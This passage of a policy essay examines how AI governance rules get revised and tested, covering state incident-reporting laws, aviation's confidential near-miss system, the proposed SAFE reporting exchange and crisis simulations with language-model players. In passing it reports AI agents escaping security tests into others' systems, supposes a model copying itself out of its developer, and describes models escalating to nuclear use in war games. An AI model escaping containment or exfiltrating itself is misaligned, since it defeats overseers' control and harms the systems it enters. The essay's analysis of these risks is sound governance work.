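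The ban is a fairly clear case of people seeing a harm and changing a rule. The delay is more ambiguous. It addressed a documented problem, the late standards, but there was also commercial pressure for it, as the heads of dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The Commission could not have learned from the high-risk rules in operation, because nobody had yet had to follow them. The delay postpones the first trial of those rules, and the discovery of any mistakes in them, by at least 16 months.

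### Three American states

The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Three states are now trying different rules for the largest AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

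The effects of the three laws are hard to separate because the same few companies are subject to all of them. A company that has to inform New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to inform California, so from January 2027 it will be hard to observe the effects of the 15-day deadline alone. Serious incidents may also be too rare to compare the deadlines statistically.

The audits could reveal more than incident reports. Both reporting deadlines start only once a company knows about an incident, so neither would have required Anthropic to report its missing filters during the eleven months when nobody there had noticed the problem. An independent auditor might have found it, and could also check whether companies had reported everything they should. Because the same companies operate nationwide, an Illinois audit could expose weaknesses in the other states' rules.

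California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027, and another state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions. Legislators can copy one another informally, but no institution seems to have the job of comparing results across the three states. This is like letting each district in the earlier school example choose its own teaching method without having anyone compare the test scores.

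Congress could end these trials through federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies should not have to bear the real burden of following dozens of conflicting rules.

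A national law passed after several years of results could spread the rules that had worked best. But if Congress overrode the states before 2028, the Illinois audits might never take place, and a single untested national standard would replace three partly tested state ones. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further, although companies would still face some differences between states.

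### Companies that cannot see one another's plans

Each company can revise its own policy, but some emergencies would need several organisations to act together. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that company policies concentrate on preventing disasters and contain little about joint responses if prevention fails. If a model copied itself out of its developer's computers but could not improve itself, the developer, cloud companies, rival laboratories and governments might all need to respond, and they might not have discussed how beforehand.

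Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When players do not know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position, since they disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are and do not know how others would respond if someone crossed one.

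Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An authority would describe possible emergencies, and companies and government agencies would file statements of what they would do and what would trigger it. The authority could then look for gaps and incompatible plans. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Participants would not have to agree on how likely each emergency was. But Mengesha expects companies to resist precise commitments, because ambiguity helps them bargain with regulators and competitors.

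Under Anthropic's current policy, whether the company delays AI development depends partly on what it knows about its rivals. If it clearly leads in highly capable AI, it promises to delay further development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it promises to match their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. The company warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. Two companies willing to delay on these terms could therefore both continue development because neither could verify the other's safeguards.

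Published risk reports could supply some of that information. Twelve companies now have safety frameworks, but Williams and Freund noted in March 2026 that no leading developer other than Anthropic explained its decisions about internal models in a comparably structured way. Rivals can therefore learn much more from Anthropic's mistakes than Anthropic can from theirs.

### Quick revision and easy retreat

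Anthropic can revise its policy within weeks because it does not need its competitors' consent. Its board must approve each change in consultation with the oversight trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. This makes it as easy to weaken a promise as to correct a mistake. In the World Trade Organization, by contrast, a single member can block an improvement to the written rules, but no member can weaken them alone.

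The Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause suggests a middle course, because it let countries tighten controls much more easily than by ordinary amendment. An AI company could likewise tighten its policy at once but give 90 days' notice before loosening it, and ask an outside reviewer to publish an opinion in that time. This rule would have kept the stricter insider standard in force when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company might have responded by delaying the model, improving its security or openly breaking the policy. The public would have learned something from any of these responses.

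Fast revision has already replaced tests that did not work, clarified thresholds before Anthropic declared that it had met one, and led to reports that exposed a serious gap. The early company policies also gave legislators in California, New York and Europe a model. Whether the policies have made AI safer is less certain. Citing an international scientific report, Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that there is still little evidence about how well such measures work in practice.

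Finding out that something is wrong is now often the slowest part of revising the rules. Anthropic produced five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026, but it had taken eleven months to notice the missing filters. METR's review of the August report appeared twelve weeks after the report. Faster amendment procedures would not have shortened either delay.

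## Learning without waiting for a real failure

Anthropic's missing filters apparently caused no harm, so the company learned about the gap without a disaster. Safety researchers use the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. If people can learn from near misses or imagined failures, an institution might gain some experience before its decisive test.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn when they have experienced very few events. It describes two strategies, studying a rare event in much more detail and simulating experience the organisation has not had. Either way, the organisation's members need to agree on what an event meant and be right about it.

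People who study one event closely may settle on a single persuasive story, as many of the League of Nations' founders did about the outbreak of war in 1914. Near misses are ambiguous, because a narrowly avoided plane collision shows both that the danger is real and that pilots can avoid it. An imagined crisis includes only the problems its designers thought of.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

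In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a controller and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to share the information with other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 had the same misunderstanding and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976 NASA began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots had less reason to fear it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle a report:

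1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it reveals a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. The staff send back the strip that bears the reporter's name, which serves as proof of reporting, and destroy the original report.
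5. Reports that the analysts examine in detail go into a public database, without names.

The proof is valuable because the FAA will not fine or suspend someone who reported an inadvertent violation within ten days. This protection does not apply if the violation involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, or if the person had another violation in the previous five years.

The system received 106,087 reports in 2023 and more than two million in its first 48 years. Over those 48 years, its analysts sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight.

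The effect of near misses on safety is harder to measure. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016) analysed data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from accidents, including those of other airlines, and from near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not from near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned when a near miss fell into a recognised category that had already caused accidents. That is discouraging for AI, where people most need to learn about dangers that have not yet caused an accident.

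The study measured learning from near misses in general, so it cannot show how much NASA's system contributes. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European pilots. It found that confidential reporting helps airlines learn, but that airlines learned too little from incidents caused by pilots' poor decisions.

The numbers can also be hard to interpret. In one month of surveillance data, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 interactions at New York's JFK airport, and 5 times in 16,433 at Memphis. The rate at Memphis was more than five times as high. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its staff may have been better at moving aircraft close together. With so few events, much of the difference could also be chance.

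Even clear warnings are useless if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A working group had made recommendations after a near miss at the same spot in 2013, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters had more than 15,000 near misses around the airport, 85 of them extremely close, according to the magazine Flying.

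The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the FAA had data on the repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time (summarised in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). The error was visible and the FAA had the authority to correct it, but it lacked the will to change the helicopter route.

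### A reporting system for AI

In August 2026 a coalition of technology companies and other organisations proposed a similar system for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). AI agents had recently escaped from controlled security tests and entered other organisations' computer systems. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and an update on repairs within 90 days. They would also report certain near misses and keep records of the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. An Nvidia executive compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder.

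The draft would require a company to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation, which rules out one likely excuse. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) emphasises learning over blame and cites NASA's system as an example. But SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that report, whereas the FAA conditionally promises not to punish pilots who do. SAFE's supporters are counting on the existing habit in cybersecurity of sharing information about threats.

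That may not be enough. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine industries. American railways copied the aviation system and also had NASA administer theirs, but only 23 of 800 companies joined. AI developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other programmes with trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

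Wei and Heim find that a single reporting system rarely works for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. A reporting system for AI would therefore probably need a confidential channel for near misses, run by a body that cannot punish anyone, alongside the legal duty to report serious incidents that some states already impose. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would similarly make reporting mandatory for the most serious events and voluntary for near misses.

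The lessons would also have to reach people outside the companies. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot argues that SAFE should keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons from them, as NASA does. The pilot warns against withholding a lesson just because it would embarrass a company.

Near misses are also hard to define. Aviation can use the distance between two aircraft, but AI developers have no agreed measure of how close they came to losing control of a model. Companies will miss useful warnings if the definition is too narrow, and their staff will be overwhelmed by trivial reports if it is too broad. Hospitals have plenty of reports, but *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3 per cent of reported incidents included written recommendations for preventing a recurrence.

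### Rehearsing a crisis with officials

Near misses reveal only problems that have already begun to appear. Governments hold exercises to practise for other problems. The organisers write a scenario and release it piece by piece, for example as news reports, intelligence or calls from other agencies. Officials play themselves or take assigned roles, and must make decisions before they know what comes next. Afterwards the players and observers discuss what went wrong, and the organisers write recommendations.

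In October 2016, about 950 people from the British government, health services and local emergency bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for such a pandemic and listed 22 lessons.

The exercise led officials to draft emergency legislation. This draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, so Parliament could pass a long and complicated law within days. But by June 2020 the government had finished work on only 8 of the 22 lessons, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

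Cygnus also reflected its designers' assumptions. The players joined the scenario in its seventh week, when influenza was already widespread, so they practised coping with mass illness but not stopping transmission. The public inquiry into Covid-19 later concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

Exercises about advanced AI have mostly been smaller. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 before it published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In each, a small group of players spent a few hours acting as the American and Chinese governments, the leading companies and the AI systems. The exercises helped the project write its forecast, but the players had no plans of their own to correct afterwards.

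The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, came closer to the Cygnus model. In 2024 it held two exercises on AI security incidents, with about 150 participants from government and companies. In January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The playbook is voluntary and covers a much narrower problem than a race between rival governments.

### Language models as players

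An exercise for hundreds of officials takes months to organise, so governments seldom repeat one. Researchers can simulate a crisis hundreds of times if language models play the parts. They give each model a description of the state or company it represents, including its interests and any private information, and a list of possible actions. The models exchange messages and choose what to do, and a program or another model works out the consequences. The researchers can then change one rule and run the simulation again.

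Most such experiments so far concern war. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, copies of the same model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions ranging from talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends this method to the legal and moral harm that models do as military decision-makers.

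In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They bluffed and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. None of them chose to give way, even under severe pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Real leaders do sometimes give way, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962.

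Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave models the same scenario. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but Payne notes that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. The models also failed to allow for differences between opponents.

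Models can imitate people better when given more information about them. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The models predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. They were less accurate at predicting behaviour in economic games, which are closer to bargaining. Researchers also cannot interview the head of a rival government for two hours and trust the answers.

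A simulation can still be useful without copying anyone exactly. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to test theories of why states fight, such as their difficulty in making credible promises. It does not claim that models behave like real leaders. Researchers can read the models' private reasoning, whereas historians had to wait decades to read Stalin's cables.

### Testing a draft treaty for loopholes

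It may be easier for a model to imitate people looking for ways around a rule than to imitate a particular leader. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies respond to AI rules by splitting up or relabelling their products to avoid the stricter categories. Paz recommends simulating rules before adopting them, to expose such responses rather than to predict the future, but has not run an experiment.

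Suppose governments draft a treaty under which an AI company must tell an international secretariat within 72 hours of confirming that one of its deployed systems has entered someone else's computers without permission. Testers set up a game in which AI models play three companies, two governments and the secretariat for a simulated year. A program generates incidents at random and shows each one only to the company concerned. The company can report the incident, hide it or argue that the treaty does not cover it. It loses customers if it reports an incident and pays a fine if the secretariat catches it hiding one.

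Unlike a real secretariat, the testers know how many incidents happened, so they can compare that number with the reports, read the companies' reasoning and rewrite the text. The table uses invented figures to show how three rounds of 1,000 games might go.

| Draft | Reported, out of 10,000 incidents | Most common way around it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 5,500 | Calling the system a test, not a deployment | Cover all systems, including tests |
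| Second draft | 7,000 | Never formally "confirming" an incident | Start the 72 hours at the first suspicion |
| Third draft | 8,200 | Keeping few records, so that nobody suspects anything | Require records and allow inspections |

The third loophole appears only because the second repair made it a disadvantage to have suspicions. Under a real treaty, governments might need years to notice each of these problems and agree on the next text, whereas the testers could go through all three drafts in days. They should also count useless reports, since a company might comply with a broad rule by flooding the secretariat with trivial information.

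Before trusting the result, the testers could try the method on a law with a known loophole. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, so companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite research showing that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this gap. If the models play companies under the old law and never find the exemption, their failure to find a flaw in the treaty is little evidence that the treaty has none. The testers would have to disguise the law, because the models may have read about it.

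More games help only up to a point. If the models use a certain trick in a fraction *p* of games, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* games is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A trick that appears in one game in 500 has about an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a thousand games, and more than a 99 per cent chance in three thousand. But even a million games will not reveal a trick that would never occur to the model. A company's lawyers, who know its contracts and have months to think, may well find something the model did not. The testers could reduce this risk by using several different models and by paying outside lawyers for every loophole they find.

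### Stakes, secrets and the will to act

The treaty game also assumes that the testers know what the parties want. Anyone simulating the Baruch Plan in 1946 would have had to guess Stalin's intentions, and a wrong guess might have led them to favour a treaty he would have secretly broken.

Inviting the real parties does not fully solve this problem. A government that rehearses a crisis alongside its rivals has reason to hide how it would really behave, and a company that spots a loophole may prefer to keep it secret and use it later. Each government can hold its own exercises in private, where its officials can be more honest, but then other governments do not learn from them.

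A rehearsed failure is also easier to dismiss than a real one, because nobody has been hurt and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can call the scenario unrealistic. The United crew's near miss did not lead to a shared reporting system, but the crash of Flight 514 did.

Real deaths do not guarantee action either. The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision. Six months later, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) credited Congress with significant steps but wrote that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps.

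Governments could commit themselves before an exercise to act on what it reveals. An AI treaty might require a yearly rehearsal and let its technical panel propose fixes. These would take effect after 60 days unless a large majority of members voted against them, a voting rule like the one for automatic cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Members might accept this rule for small changes, such as counting a reporting deadline from the first suspicion. They would be much less likely to accept it for inspections of their most secret laboratories, where each government would still need to be convinced by the rehearsal's results.
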